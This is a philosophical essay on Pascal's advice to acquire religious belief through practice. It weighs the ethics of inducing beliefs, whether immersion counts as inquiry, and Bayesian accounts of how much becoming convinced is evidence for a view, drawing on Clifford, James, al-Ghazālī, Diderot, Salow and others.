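To test the limits of this defence, suppose a man called Martin begins with a credence of 0.2 that Christianity is true, or odds of four to one against. He follows Pascal's advice for two years, and his credence rises to 0.9, or odds of nine to one in favour.

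In one version of the story, Martin has attended mass, made friends and become calmer and kinder, but he has come across nothing that he thinks more likely if Christianity is true than if it is false. When people ask why he believes, he can only say that it now seems obvious. He knows why it seems obvious, and the explanation would be the same if there were no God. His kindness may show that the religious life is good for him, but it isn't evidence that Christianity is true. On Winters's principle, he will find it hard to go on regarding himself as a believer once he has thought this through. On Vavova's and Elga's principles, he should give up the confidence he has gained. That may take a while, since the habit took two years to form. He could still go to mass for the company, which requires no belief.

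In the other version, Martin spends the two years in the same way but also studies the biblical prophecies, which Pascal considered the strongest proof of Christianity. The prophecies give him a reason to believe. To raise his probability for Christianity from 0.2 to 0.9, the match between the prophecies and later events would have to be 36 times as likely if Christianity is true as if it is false, because multiplying odds of one to four by 36 gives odds of nine to one. Martin rereads the passages, and the match seems to him about that strong.

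Martin's sister has never practised. She reads the same passages with the same care and judges the match only twice as likely if Christianity is true as if it is false. If she had started from 0.2, this would have raised her credence to about 0.33. The gap between her ratio of 2 and Martin's 36 may mean that he has learned to read the texts well, or that two years of mass have made him too generous in judging the match. There is some reason to suspect the second, because he has heard some of these prophecies read aloud every December as foretelling Christ, and the illusory truth effect may have swayed him.

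Martin can check this by comparing his present opinion of the prophecies with any notes he made before he began. He can also see whether he applies the same standard to predictions that other religions claim as fulfilled, and separate the parts of his reason that require a believer's perspective from those that do not. He and his sister could agree on whether a passage was written before the event it seems to predict, since that is a question for historians. Two years of practice would be most likely to sway him on questions such as whether the passage is really about Christ. His sister's judgment on those questions may be biased too, since she may have her own reasons for not wanting to be impressed.

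The confirming experiences that Davis mentions do worst in these checks. If Martin feels that God is present when he prays, he has to remember that the prayer exercises in Luhrmann's experiment also led to unusual experiences. The feeling would be better evidence if it had come to him on his first visit to a church, before he had practised anything.

Suppose that after all this Martin decides that the match is about four times as likely if Christianity is true. He then has even odds, or a credence of 0.5. That is well above where he started, and his having started reading only because of a bet is no objection to it. But it is too low for him to believe Christianity, unless he finds further reasons or lets the habit raise his credence without them.

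## Whether it is permissible to induce a belief for its benefits

Inducing a belief is an action, and like other actions it can be reasonable or unreasonable. When Martin took up the practice, he thought Christianity four times as likely to be false as true. Whether he was right to begin is a separate question from whether two years of practice left him with good reasons for his belief. Philosophers have sometimes answered one of these questions and drawn conclusions about the other.

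### A reasonable act and an unreasonable belief

In an example that the philosopher Derek Parfit adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open his safe. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children in five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, because they could identify his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He swallows it and is soon reeling about the room, begging the robber to go on hurting him. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber gives up and flees.

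Taking the drug is plainly reasonable, even though it makes the man irrational for as long as it lasts. Parfit used the case to argue that acting on a motive can be irrational even when it is rational to acquire that motive and would be irrational to lose it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is about to have a boil lanced and knows that people who expect pain tend to feel more of it. She gets herself to believe that the procedure will be painless, and it hurts less than it otherwise would have. She does well to acquire this belief, although she has no evidence for it and it is false, since the procedure still hurts a little. Conversely, a man who reads his colleague's private letters to win a bet does something wrong but may come away with well-supported beliefs about the colleague.

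At most, then, the wager shows that taking holy water is reasonable. Even this is less clear than it is for taking the drug in Parfit's case. That drug wears off, so once the police have come, the man can judge in his right mind whether he chose well. Pascal's convert never returns to his earlier state, so he can review his decision only with the beliefs it led him to acquire.

### Clifford's shipowner

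The classic case against inducing beliefs comes from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has come home safely from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is sound. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though nobody would have found out.

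Clifford answers the objection that the shipowner's only fault was to let the ship sail without an inspection, whatever he believed. He argues that someone who holds a belief, or even wishes to hold it, cannot investigate it as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. This applies directly to Pascal's unbeliever, who has chosen his answer before he starts. But it is too strong as a general claim, since scientists often test theories they hope are true and use methods such as blind trials to keep their hopes from affecting the result.

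Clifford also argues that no belief is private, because people pass their beliefs on to neighbours and children. A thief may do little harm by taking one purse, but he makes himself dishonest, and Clifford thinks that a man who believes something without evidence likewise makes himself credulous. If enough people do so, a society loses the habit of testing what it hears. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

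Clifford's concern for others applies to Pascal's convert, even though the convert seems to risk only his own time and pleasures. Pascal tells the unbeliever to learn from people who have already been through the process. Their confidence is poor evidence that God exists if practice produced it, but a newcomer may easily take it for good evidence. Each convert then helps to persuade the next. Clifford's claim about credulity is weaker. He gives no evidence that people who induce one belief become careless about their other beliefs, and some people are devout at mass and very exacting at work.

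Clifford says that a man who pushes away his doubts, and deliberately avoids books and people that might raise them, leads a life that is "one long sin against mankind". Davis's advice to spend time with believers and never question the central claims of religion comes close to recommending such a life. But Clifford allows more than his famous sentence suggests. He says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they are entitled to believe, because acting and watching the results can give them evidence that may justify belief later. By this rule a man could take part in church life for a year to see what he learned, provided that he kept an open mind.

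Clifford's claim that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence is hard to defend. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extraterrestrials abduct him and threaten to destroy humankind unless he acquires a belief for which he lacks adequate evidence. They give him pills that each produce the belief for a day. Surely he should take them. His own argument supports this, because he condemns unsupported beliefs for the harm they do to other people, and here refusing would cause the harm.

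The encyclopedia uses such cases to develop what it calls the Duty Argument. Doing what morality requires is never irrational, all things considered, and morality could require someone to induce a belief that his evidence does not support. Inducing such a belief can therefore be rational, all things considered. An opponent can accept the whole argument, because its conclusion is about the act of swallowing the pill, not the belief that results. Clifford would still have a belief that his evidence did not support, just as Parfit's householder is still raving after making the right choice.

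The philosopher Richard Gale objects that being a morally responsible person requires having good reasons for each of one's beliefs, so someone who induces an unsupported belief in effect denies his own personhood. That may be a real loss, but it would be strange to admire Clifford if he let everyone die to avoid it.

### James's reply

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), answered Clifford that people who want knowledge have two aims, to gain truth and to avoid error. Someone who never believes anything makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James thinks Clifford's preference for avoiding error comes from a fear of being duped, which is as much a feeling as any hope. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers it is better to stay out of battle forever than risk a single wound.

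James limits his permission to choices between two hypotheses, and the choice must be live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James's American audience could not seriously consider believing in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect, so for them that choice was dead. A choice is forced if there is no third option. A person can avoid choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one by staying at home, but he has to either accept a given truth or go without it. A choice is momentous if the chance is unique, the stakes are high or the decision is hard to reverse, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

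James holds that when a choice meets all three conditions and "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds", people's feelings may, and in fact must, decide it. He argues that someone who leaves the question open is also following a feeling and runs the same risk of missing the truth. He excludes almost all scientific questions because they can wait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that James's permission to believe requires only that decisive evidence be lacking now, even if more could turn up. On this reading, he permits much more than his own wording does, since the permission would cover questions that a few more years of study might settle. But the permission is also temporary, because if good evidence appears on one side, the person has to follow it. James's believer therefore has to notice new evidence, which he is unlikely to do if he follows Davis's rule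 of never questioning.

James's strongest examples are truths that people can reach only by trusting first. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects the others to stay seated. If the passengers all believed that the others would resist with them, they would resist, and the belief would come true. Whether God exists does not depend on anyone's belief, but James suggests that the evidence may come only to people who have trusted God first, just as nobody gets to know a person by demanding proof at every step.

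Allen Wood objects that any rule about belief, including James's own, might keep people from some truths. The encyclopedia answers that James had a more specific complaint, that Clifford's rule keeps people from truths they can learn only by believing first. The example of friendship does not quite support that complaint. A man can be warm to a stranger, and so find out whether the stranger likes him, without first believing it. If God is like the stranger, people may need to make some advances, but it is less clear that they need to believe.

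James is scornful of Pascal's method, though one might expect him to approve of it. He writes that a faith in masses and holy water adopted after "a mechanical calculation" would lack "the inner soul of faith's reality", and adds that if we were God we would probably enjoy refusing such believers their reward. He also thinks the method is useless to people who have no existing tendency to believe. In his example, the Mahdi could offer a Protestant infinite happiness on the same terms, and the Protestant would not be moved.

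James's complaint applies better to an unbeliever who has just started attending mass than to one who has attended for years. Pascal expected people to forget the calculation as they came to love the religious life, and Bennett's Lucrezia can acquire a genuine concern for others even though she sought it for her own benefit. James also calls Pascal's argument "a regular clincher" for people whose feelings already incline them towards faith. So he seems to object less to inducing belief in general than to inducing a belief that the person has no inclination towards.

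### Mackie and the long odds

Mackie objects that following Pascal's method "is to do violence to one's reason and understanding", because it uses tricks that work on the passions. The passage, which Davis quotes at length, shows that Mackie had long odds in mind. He says that if the odds against God's existence are n to one and n is large, cultivating a belief in God means rejecting every rational principle for believing under uncertainty.

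Davis replies that Pascal meant his method only for questions that reason cannot settle, but this gives up much of the wager. With its usual infinite prize, the wager gives someone with a credence of 0.001 in God's existence as much reason to start taking holy water as someone with a credence of 0.5. Anyone who defends the method on the basis of this form of the wager therefore has to defend it even for people who think God's existence very unlikely.

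Jordan (2008), in *On Joining the Ranks of the Faithful*, prefers to limit the method to beliefs that the evidence leaves open, because he thinks self-deception is a danger mainly when one induces a belief one takes to be false. He recommends accepting the proposition as a premise in one's thinking and then acting on it, neither of which requires hiding anything from oneself. He also considers whether cultivating an unsupported belief might be wrong whatever the benefits, and thinks nobody could seriously say so of a hiker in the Alps who does it to improve his chance of survival. According to *Religion and Secular Utility* (2013), Jordan's own wager, modelled on James's, applies only when the arguments for and against God are roughly balanced.

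This allows Jordan to keep a weak form of evidentialism, the view that people ought to follow their evidence. Under the strong form, a person should believe a proposition if and only if believing it fits the evidence, so he must suspend judgement when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the weak form, he should believe what the evidence supports, but is free to believe or not when it supports neither side.

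Jordan is right that inducing a belief is less bad when the evidence is balanced, but it still makes a person's credence less accurate in expectation. A common way to score a credence's accuracy is to square its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose that a man's evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in God's existence and he works himself up to 0.9. His expected score, judged by his evidence, rises from 0.25 to 0.41. If his evidence supports only 0.2, as Martin's did, the same credence of 0.9 raises the expected score from 0.16 to 0.65. The loss of accuracy is about three times as large in Martin's case (0.49 against 0.16).

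Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal’s Wager*, agrees with Mackie about someone who sees no good grounds for preferring any religion. But he also considers someone who already finds the case for Christianity strong and suspects that his remaining doubts are due to original sin, which on Christian teaching has damaged human judgement. Feser thinks this person can reasonably ignore his doubts and throw himself into religious life, as the mathematician John Nash learns to ignore his hallucinations in the film *A Beautiful Mind*.

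Nash could in principle ask other people whether they saw what he saw. The man in Feser's example has no such check. The doctrine he uses to explain away his doubts belongs to the religion he doubts, so he can rely on it only as far as he already believes. Feser's defence therefore works best for someone who almost believes already.

### Practising without believing

Pascal's defenders can avoid most of these difficulties by asking people only to act, rather than believe. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, calls this an acceptance wager and gives Michael Rota's version as an example. Rota argues that if Christianity has at least a 50% chance of being true, it is rational to commit oneself to living a Christian life. He then argues from evidence, including arguments about the resurrection, that the chance is at least that high. People can decide to go to church and pray, and nobody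 doubts that there can be practical reasons for doing so. Clifford would not object to the principle, since he allows people to act on probabilities.

The evidence need not make Christianity 50% likely, as long as it leaves it some reasonable chance of being true. Let p be the probability that Christianity is true, G the gain from living as a Christian if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. Living as a Christian is then worth doing when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or p is greater than L ÷ (G + L). This threshold is 0.5 if the gain and the loss are equal, and 0.1 if the gain is nine times the loss. Martin is well above 0.1. Jackson also notes that the threshold can be lower than Rota's if the benefits are large.

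This seems to be the most defensible form of Pascal's advice, but a person who follows it and never comes to believe may miss much. Jackson points out that belief may be necessary for salvation, or at least an important part of a religious commitment. If so, conduct alone would not win the bet. Some comforts also depend on belief. John Henry Newman described a dying factory girl who says that she could go mad if this life were all there was and she could never tell her dead mother how much she loved her. Behaving as if she would see her mother again would do her little good. John Stuart Mill thought that people in her position could at least hope, provided that what they hoped for might be true for all they knew and that hoping did some good.

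Practising without belief also has moral risks. *Reversing Pascal* argues that someone who turns to a religious life greatly increases his risk of hypocrisy, self-deception and inauthenticity, and that a God who cared about morality would probably punish religious wrongdoers more severely than secular ones. The claim about God's punishments is at least as speculative as Pascal's claim about his rewards, but the risk of hypocrisy exists whether or not God does. The creed that Catholics recite on Sundays opens with "I believe", so a man who accepts it without believing it says something false about himself when he recites it. He can reduce the risk by being as open as Davis's honest sceptic, who tells anyone who asks that she does not believe.

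Someone who takes Rota's advice may also come to believe without meaning to. He does much the same things each week as someone who takes Pascal's, and his more modest aim does not protect him from the influence of these practices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief is "catching", so someone who practises out of hope but thinks he ought not to believe would have to protect himself from the effects of his practice. The field studies suggest that the effect is usually weaker than this.

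### Whether benefits can make a belief rational

All these arguments assume that the benefits of a belief can justify a person in acquiring it but cannot make the belief itself rational. Susanna Rinard rejects this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her 2017 argument, she holds that a single standard of rationality applies to every state a person can be in, whether carrying an umbrella, walking the dog or believing in God. She thinks this is simpler than one standard for beliefs and another for everything else, and that it better explains why scientists find simple theories attractive. On her view, if believing in God would be best for the unbeliever, the belief could be rational for him even if his evidence did not support it.

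The main objection draws on Hieronymi's argument that to believe something is to answer the question of whether it is true, so people cannot believe it for a benefit that has no bearing on the answer. A defender of Rinard could reply that people can have reasons for states they cannot enter at will. A man with a long drive tomorrow has a reason to be asleep by ten, although he cannot fall asleep by considering it. But this is a reason to go to bed early, and nobody would call him rational for being asleep. If the benefits of believing are like the benefits of sleep, they make the belief desirable and give the person a reason to take steps to acquire it, which is all Pascal's advice requires.

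Rinard's standard also has an odd consequence for Parfit's householder. His raving would seem to be rational by that standard, because it saved his children. Rinard could accept this and add that the evidence still supports his beliefs badly. The dispute would then be mostly about the word "rational", but we could no longer use the word to say that the evidence supports a belief. If an engineer says it is rational to believe a bridge is safe, her listeners want to know whether they can cross it, and they would be alarmed to learn she meant only that the belief was good for her.

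### When the evidence is not balanced

James and Jordan would not have permitted Martin to induce the belief at the start, because they defend inducing a belief only when the evidence leaves the question open, and he thought the evidence favoured one side by four to one. Jackson's defence from permissivism does not require an exact tie, but it does require evidence that allows a reasonable person to believe, and Martin did not think his evidence allowed this. Clifford would not permit Martin to induce the belief even if the odds were equal.

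Other arguments apply to Martin however the evidence is balanced. He may live as a Christian if the stakes are high enough given his credence, and he may take a belief-inducing pill to save humankind. If Rinard is right, a sufficiently useful belief could be rational for him even at a credence of 0.2 or 0.001.

A man in Martin's position who knows all this has a motive to decide that the evidence is more balanced than he first thought. Because the matter is complicated and able people disagree about it, he can easily persuade himself to raise his probability from 0.2 to 0.5 before he begins the religious practice. Clifford's shipowner began in much the same way, by reminding himself of the ship's earlier safe voyages.

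## When immersion is a way of finding out

Unlike Martin, who knew which answer he wanted before he started, some people take up a practice without having chosen one. They suspect that nobody can properly judge a religion, a political movement or a way of life from outside, so they immerse themselves, spending time with people who hold the view and joining in their practices. They may learn things that no book could have taught them. They may also come away convinced without having learned anything that bears on whether the view is true, and the two outcomes can feel the same.

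### What only participants can learn

In 1095 the theologian al-Ghazālī left a famous teaching post in Baghdad to live as a Sufi, a Muslim mystic. He explained why in *Deliverance from Error* (translated by Richard McCarthy, 1980). He had started with the Sufis' books, because he found theory easier than practice, and had learned all that reading could teach him. He concluded that what set the Sufis apart had to be experienced. He compared this to the difference between defining drunkenness, as a sober doctor can, and being drunk. He gave away his money, apart from what he and his children needed, and spent nearly two years in Damascus in prayer and seclusion. He kept to this life as far as he could for about ten years, and became certain that nobody lived better than the Sufis.

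The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a similar point in *Transformative Experience* (2014) about durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit. People can learn its taste only by eating it. Some experiences, such as having a child, also change what people want. Paul imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires and tell her how wonderful it is. Their advice is hard to use because they now have vampires' tastes, and she cannot know what that is like without becoming one. Paul thinks she could still reasonably choose to become a vampire if she wanted to discover what it was like.

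Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to learn to value something. In one example, a student signs up for a class on classical music because she suspects there is more in it than she can hear. She cannot fully explain why she should take the class, since only someone who already loved the music could do that, and she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. Callard argues that the student is still acting rationally, on reasons she only partly grasps and expects to understand better. Pascal's unbeliever, by contrast, takes holy water for the sake of a prize, and nothing in the fragment suggests he thinks he is missing something at mass.

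Cottingham argues in *The Spiritual Dimension* that practice has to come before theory in religion. He thinks people usually reach religious understanding by taking part, and seldom by examining doctrines from a distance. He also takes up the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski's point that sorting religious language into separate metaphysical and moral claims distorts the act of worship it came from. If so, an outsider who treats "God exists" as a hypothesis and finds it improbable may be rejecting something that believers do not quite believe.

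These writers are right that a newcomer can learn a good deal by taking part, including what the practice is like, whether she would want to live that way, what members mean by their doctrines and how they treat each other in private. Some of this bears on whether the doctrines are true, for example if the members' reasons turn out to be better than outsiders suppose. But knowing what a practice is like does not settle whether it puts people in touch with anything real, and taking part may impair her judgment of that question, as being drunk impairs a man's judgment of whether he can drive.

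Al-Ghazālī's own case is weaker evidence for immersion than it first appears. He says he already had a sure faith in God, prophecy and the Last Day before he began practising, so his years of seclusion did not test those beliefs. He thought those years taught him what prophecy really was. He had also decided beforehand that the truth had to lie with one of four groups: theologians, philosophers, Sufis, and the Batinites, who followed an imam they held to be infallible. He never tried living outside these groups as, for example, a Christian monk.

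He compares people who dismiss mystical knowledge to a man born blind who hears about colours for the first time and refuses to believe in them. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests a way to check such claims. A sighted friend can tell the blind man that there is a chair on the far side of the room, and he can walk over and find it. He can then learn that his friend has some way of finding things out that he lacks, even though he will never see the chair himself.

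Al-Ghazālī offers something like the chair. He argues that astronomers know of an event that occurs only once in a thousand years, that nobody could have learned this from observation, and that a prophet must therefore have received this knowledge from God. An outsider can assess this argument, which is a strength, but it fails because astronomers can calculate long cycles from much shorter records.

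### Diderot's imam

The French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager by remarking that an imam could reason just as well this way. The remark applies even better to Pascal's advice about practice, since al-Ghazālī gave very similar advice some five and a half centuries earlier. Al-Ghazālī writes that whoever keeps company with the Sufis will get his faith in their mystical states from them. If masses make people Catholics and the company of Sufis makes people believe in Sufism, the fact that a practice produces a belief does not show that the belief is true.

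In *Thoughts on Religion* (1770), Diderot makes other remarks that bear on immersion. He says facts only a few people can witness are not enough to prove a religion that everyone is supposed to believe. He also tells of a man lost in a huge forest at night with only a small candle to guide him. A stranger, whom Diderot identifies as a theologian, advises the man to blow out the candle so that he can find his way better.

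A defender of immersion could answer that the evidence is not reserved for a few, because anyone may join. That is fair if there is only one group to join. But if each religion asks for two years, trying twenty would take forty years, so people have to choose which ones to try before they have any inside evidence. Most will choose according to whom they happen to know. Diderot and al-Ghazālī both noticed how much a person's religion depends on birth. Diderot says that only upbringing keeps a Muslim from baptism and a Christian from circumcision. Al-Ghazālī saw as a young man that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religions, and he stopped trusting the beliefs he had inherited.

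Diderot adds that the reason of a mature man despises baptism and circumcision equally, as if his own opinion had no such history. But he had spent his adult life among the freethinkers of Paris, and they may have influenced him as much as a congregation influences its members. Someone who refuses to try any religion is still immersed in some other way of life.

The candle story is unfair to al-Ghazālī, who spent years studying the arguments of each group. It fits Pascal better, because he tells the unbeliever to stop looking for proofs. Still, a person could keep his candle lit while he looks at the part of the forest the stranger recommends.

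### How much being convinced is worth

Diderot's objection is strongest if a practice convinces people equally often whether the view behind it is true or false. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 in some view and plans to spend a year among people who hold it. She thinks such a year convinces 90% of newcomers if the view is true, because they will meet good arguments for it, and 60% if it is false, because of friendship, repetition and a one-sided reading list.

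Imagine a hundred cases like hers. The view is true in 20 of them, and she ends up convinced in 18 of those. It is false in 80, and she ends up convinced in 48. So she is convinced in 66 cases altogether, and the view is true in only 18 of the 66, or about 27%. In the other 34 cases she remains unconvinced, and the view is true in 2 of them, or about 6%. In symbols, with T for "the view is true" and C for "she is convinced":

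P(T given C) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

She may feel quite sure by the end of the year, but the fact that it convinced her supports a credence of only 0.27. That figure depends on how much more often the year convinces people when the view is true than when it is false.

| Convinced if the view is true | Convinced if it is false | Credence supported by being convinced | Credence supported by being unconvinced |
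|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

If a year of practice would convince 90% of people whether or not the doctrine is true, becoming convinced is no evidence for the doctrine. Likewise, if Pascal's practice would make the unbeliever believe whether or not God exists, the resulting belief is no evidence for God. Conversion could be much stronger evidence when the practice converts few people. If a practice convinced 5% of newcomers when its doctrine was true and 0.5% when it was false, becoming convinced would raise a newcomer's credence in the doctrine from 0.2 to about 0.71.

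In every row, the average of the two possible credences, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the 0.2 she started with. With 90% and 60%, for instance, it is 0.66 × 0.27 + 0.34 × 0.06, or 0.18 + 0.02. The average always equals the starting credence because the chance of an outcome multiplied by the credence it supports is the chance that the outcome occurs and the view is true, and these chances add up, over all the outcomes, to the chance that the view is true.

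So nobody can reasonably expect an inquiry to raise their credence on average. A man who was sure that tomorrow's newspaper would contain excellent evidence that his team had won should already think that they won. The woman's credence will probably go up, since she has a 66% chance of ending up convinced. But the rise would be only about 0.07, and the less likely fall would be twice as large.

She can expect her accuracy to improve. On the scoring rule applied to Martin, where lower is better, her expected score is 0.16 if she stays at home. If the year would convince her 90% of the time when the belief is true and 10% of the time when it is false, her expected score falls to about 0.07. If it would convince her 60% of the time when the belief is false, her expected score falls only to 0.15.

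Those figures assume that she moves to the credence that the outcome supports, but people who are convinced of something seldom settle on a credence as low as 0.27. Suppose she instead raises her credence to 0.9 whenever the year convinces her. With rates of 90% and 10%, her expected score is still good, at about 0.09. With rates of 90% and 60%, it is 0.41, much worse than if she had never gone. The two years might feel exactly alike to her, but in the second case she would mostly be making herself believe rather than finding out.

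She cannot measure the two rates directly, because nobody can run the same movement once with its doctrine true and once with it false. Rival movements offer a rough guide, and comparing them puts a number on Diderot's objection. If ten groups teach doctrines that contradict one another, and each convinces about 60% of the people who spend a year with it, at least nine of them are convincing people of something false at that rate. Unless she has reason to think the group she is joining is different, she should assume it would convince about as many people if its doctrine were false.

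The calculation uses only the fact that the year convinced her, which is a very crude summary of a year. The woman has also read books, heard arguments and seen things happen, and she can assess each of these separately, as Martin did with the prophecies. The calculation is most useful to an outsider, such as her brother, who knows only that she came back convinced. If she has learned a good argument, she may be entitled to a credence far above 0.27, however many other people the group has persuaded with bad ones. Similarly, anyone who learned geometry from the Pythagoreans, a religious brotherhood with strict rules about food, could check the proofs without following those rules.

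She should be careful not to count the same evidence twice. Once she has taken an argument into account, the fact that it convinced her adds little. Like Martin, she may also have come to judge arguments too generously, so she can rely most on those she can explain to her brother at home.

### Inquiries that can only confirm

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines a king who has heard that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a great seducer. The king does not trust the source of the rumour, so he orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he is a seducer and make up equally real-sounding ones if he is not, and he will die if he disobeys. He spends the evening describing broken hearts, and every word happens to be true. Titelbaum thinks it absurd to say the king now has good reason to believe Giacomo is a seducer. The king would have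 heard the same sort of thing in either case.

Titelbaum calls an investigation "no-lose" if someone who does not yet have good reason to believe a claim knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in rejecting the claim but will justify her in believing it if it is true. He argues that, with a few exceptions, a correct theory of justification will not allow such investigations, so an inquiry that cannot count against a claim generally cannot count in its favour.

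People do try to arrange inquiries that favour one conclusion. Parfit suggested that someone trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists, to reduce the risk of finding reasons against belief. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this cannot work for a person who keeps in mind what she is doing. He counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if, on average over its possible results, it can be expected to increase the support her evidence gives the claim. On his view, reading only books by believers may seem biased in this sense, but it is not if she knows who wrote them.

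Salow compares her to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds bad for the defendant, but the juror already knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so she should keep an open mind until the defence has spoken. Similarly, someone who opens a book by a believer already expects some impressive points. The book should make her more confident only if its points are better than she expected, and less confident if they are worse. Before she opens it, she has no reason to think they will be better than she expects.

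According to Salow, this is why someone who wants reassurance about his popularity finds it so hard to get. He could ask a loyal friend to tell him only if he is popular, but then silence would be bad news. The same reasoning applies to a newcomer who joins a group with a persuasive introductory course. She should expect the course to be persuasive, so finding it persuasive should hardly change what she believes.

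Salow writes about the evidence a person gets, not the beliefs she ends up with. He agrees that she could influence her beliefs by printing the case for a claim in a clear, bold font on good paper and the case against it in Comic Sans. He also thinks people generally make too little allowance for how their evidence was selected, so Parfit's reader may well end up believing in God. But her belief will have come from a mistake about her evidence, which is what Parfit hoped to avoid.

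Forgetting is another exception, which both Salow and Titelbaum allow for. A man could ask a friend to tell him in a year that he is popular, then forget that he asked. As far as he could tell, the compliment would be good evidence. This explains part of the appeal of Elster's forgetful convert. Such forgetting can also happen gradually in a long immersion. After several years, a member may remember the arguments he heard but not that the group chose which ones he would hear.

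Pascal's advice also has a stopping rule, since the unbeliever is to go on practising until he believes. In a similar example from Salow, someone knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and decides to keep tossing it until it has landed heads more often than tails. He is certain to get there eventually, but doing so is not always evidence of bias. If it takes him 99 tosses to reach 50 heads and 49 tails, the result favours a fair coin, because a biased one would probably have pulled ahead much earlier. Similarly, if a man practises with no time limit and becomes convinced after twenty years, his conviction is weaker evidence than if he had become convinced in a month, provided that a true view would tend to convince people sooner.

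### Hearing the critics after the believers

A newcomer might plan to spend a year with the believers and then read their critics. She would hear both sides, but the order may affect how she judges them.

Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, begins from a well-known experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. People who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same set of studies, some suggesting that it does and some that it does not. Each side became more confident of the opinion it already held, although one would expect the two sides to move closer together, or at least no further apart.

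One explanation would be that people ignore evidence against their views. Kelly quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Someone who consistently ignored opposing evidence would let chance decide his opinions. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, he would believe the one he consulted first, even if he had gone to her because her office was nearer. Kelly assumes that the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what they believe.

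However, the people in these experiments do not seem to behave like Peirce's friend. Kelly reports that they pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and find more flaws in it because they look harder. People are also better at spotting a fallacy in an argument when they reject its conclusion. A woman who has spent a year among believers may therefore read the critics carefully, find several real mistakes, and honestly report that their case was weaker than she had expected.

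McWilliams (2021) notes in *Evidentialism and belief polarization* that Kelly aims to settle whether the processes behind polarisation leave the resulting beliefs unjustified. People can be misled by looking harder for flaws on one side, even if the flaws they find are genuine. Suppose a tax office inspects only the members of one political party. Every fraud it discovers may be real, but it will still get a false impression of which party cheats more. The woman knows she has checked the believers' arguments less carefully, so she ought to suppose that some of those have flaws too.

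Philosophers disagree about whether it is an intellectual fault to hear only one side. *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering* (Flores and Woodard, 2023) describes the usual view as being that intellectual norms govern only how people respond to the evidence they have. Whether to look for more is a moral or practical question, which depends on what else they have to do and how much they care about the answer. On this view, a convert who has met only believers but reasoned well from what they told him has made no intellectual mistake.

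Flores and Woodard disagree. They imagine Claire, who gets all her information about nutrition from Guup, a website that often promotes fad diets. When Guup recommends a spoonful of coconut oil in coffee, she believes it without looking any further. In the example, the advice happens to have scientific support, though Guup does not give good evidence for it. People who learned where Claire got her opinions would trust her less about nutrition. This loss of trust is different from moral blame, since we can think that someone has lied without thinking that they are bad at forming beliefs. Flores and Woodard take the loss of trust as a sign that Claire has broken an intellectual norm about gathering evidence.

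Another of their examples, taken from the philosopher Nick Hughes, is Levi, who is afraid that his teammates dislike him. Without realising it, he looks for signs that they like him and avoids signs that they do not. Salow thinks nobody can do this knowingly.

Flores and Woodard grant that relying on a single source is sometimes fine if the source is reliable enough, so their view does not oblige everyone to give equal time to every opponent. A defender of the usual view could say that we trust Claire less only because she is badly informed. The practical result for a convert is much the same whichever side is right about the word "intellectual". If he has heard from only one side, other people have little reason to rely on his opinion of it, however well he reasons, and he has less reason to rely on it himself. If he allows for how the believers chose their evidence, as Salow's juror does,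 he will not have misled himself, but he will know less than if he had heard the other side too.

### Five questions for any immersion

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a course, a community or a religious practice, preferably before starting. Someone who has decided not to take part could ask most of the same questions about his own circle of friends.

A person considering immersion can guess how often it would convince someone like her if the view were false. If it nearly always would, she may learn a lot about the group by joining it, but her becoming convinced will be almost no evidence that the view is true. It is a good sign if some people complete the programme, understand the arguments and still disagree, and if members can explain why without saying that those people did not really try. Pascal could say that of anyone who gave up pleasure and found no faith. It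 also helps to decide beforehand when to stop and what she would count as a negative result.

*Do I meet the best critics?* It is better to talk to a critic who can reply than to rely on a chapter of objections selected by the group, which may have chosen ones it can answer. It is also better to do this early, before a year among believers makes her judge one side more harshly. Al-Ghazālī thought that nobody could see what was wrong with a science without knowing it as well as its leading practitioners. He spent nearly two years reading the philosophers and almost another year thinking about them before he judged them. But he read them without a teacher, so no philosopher could tell him when he had misunderstood.

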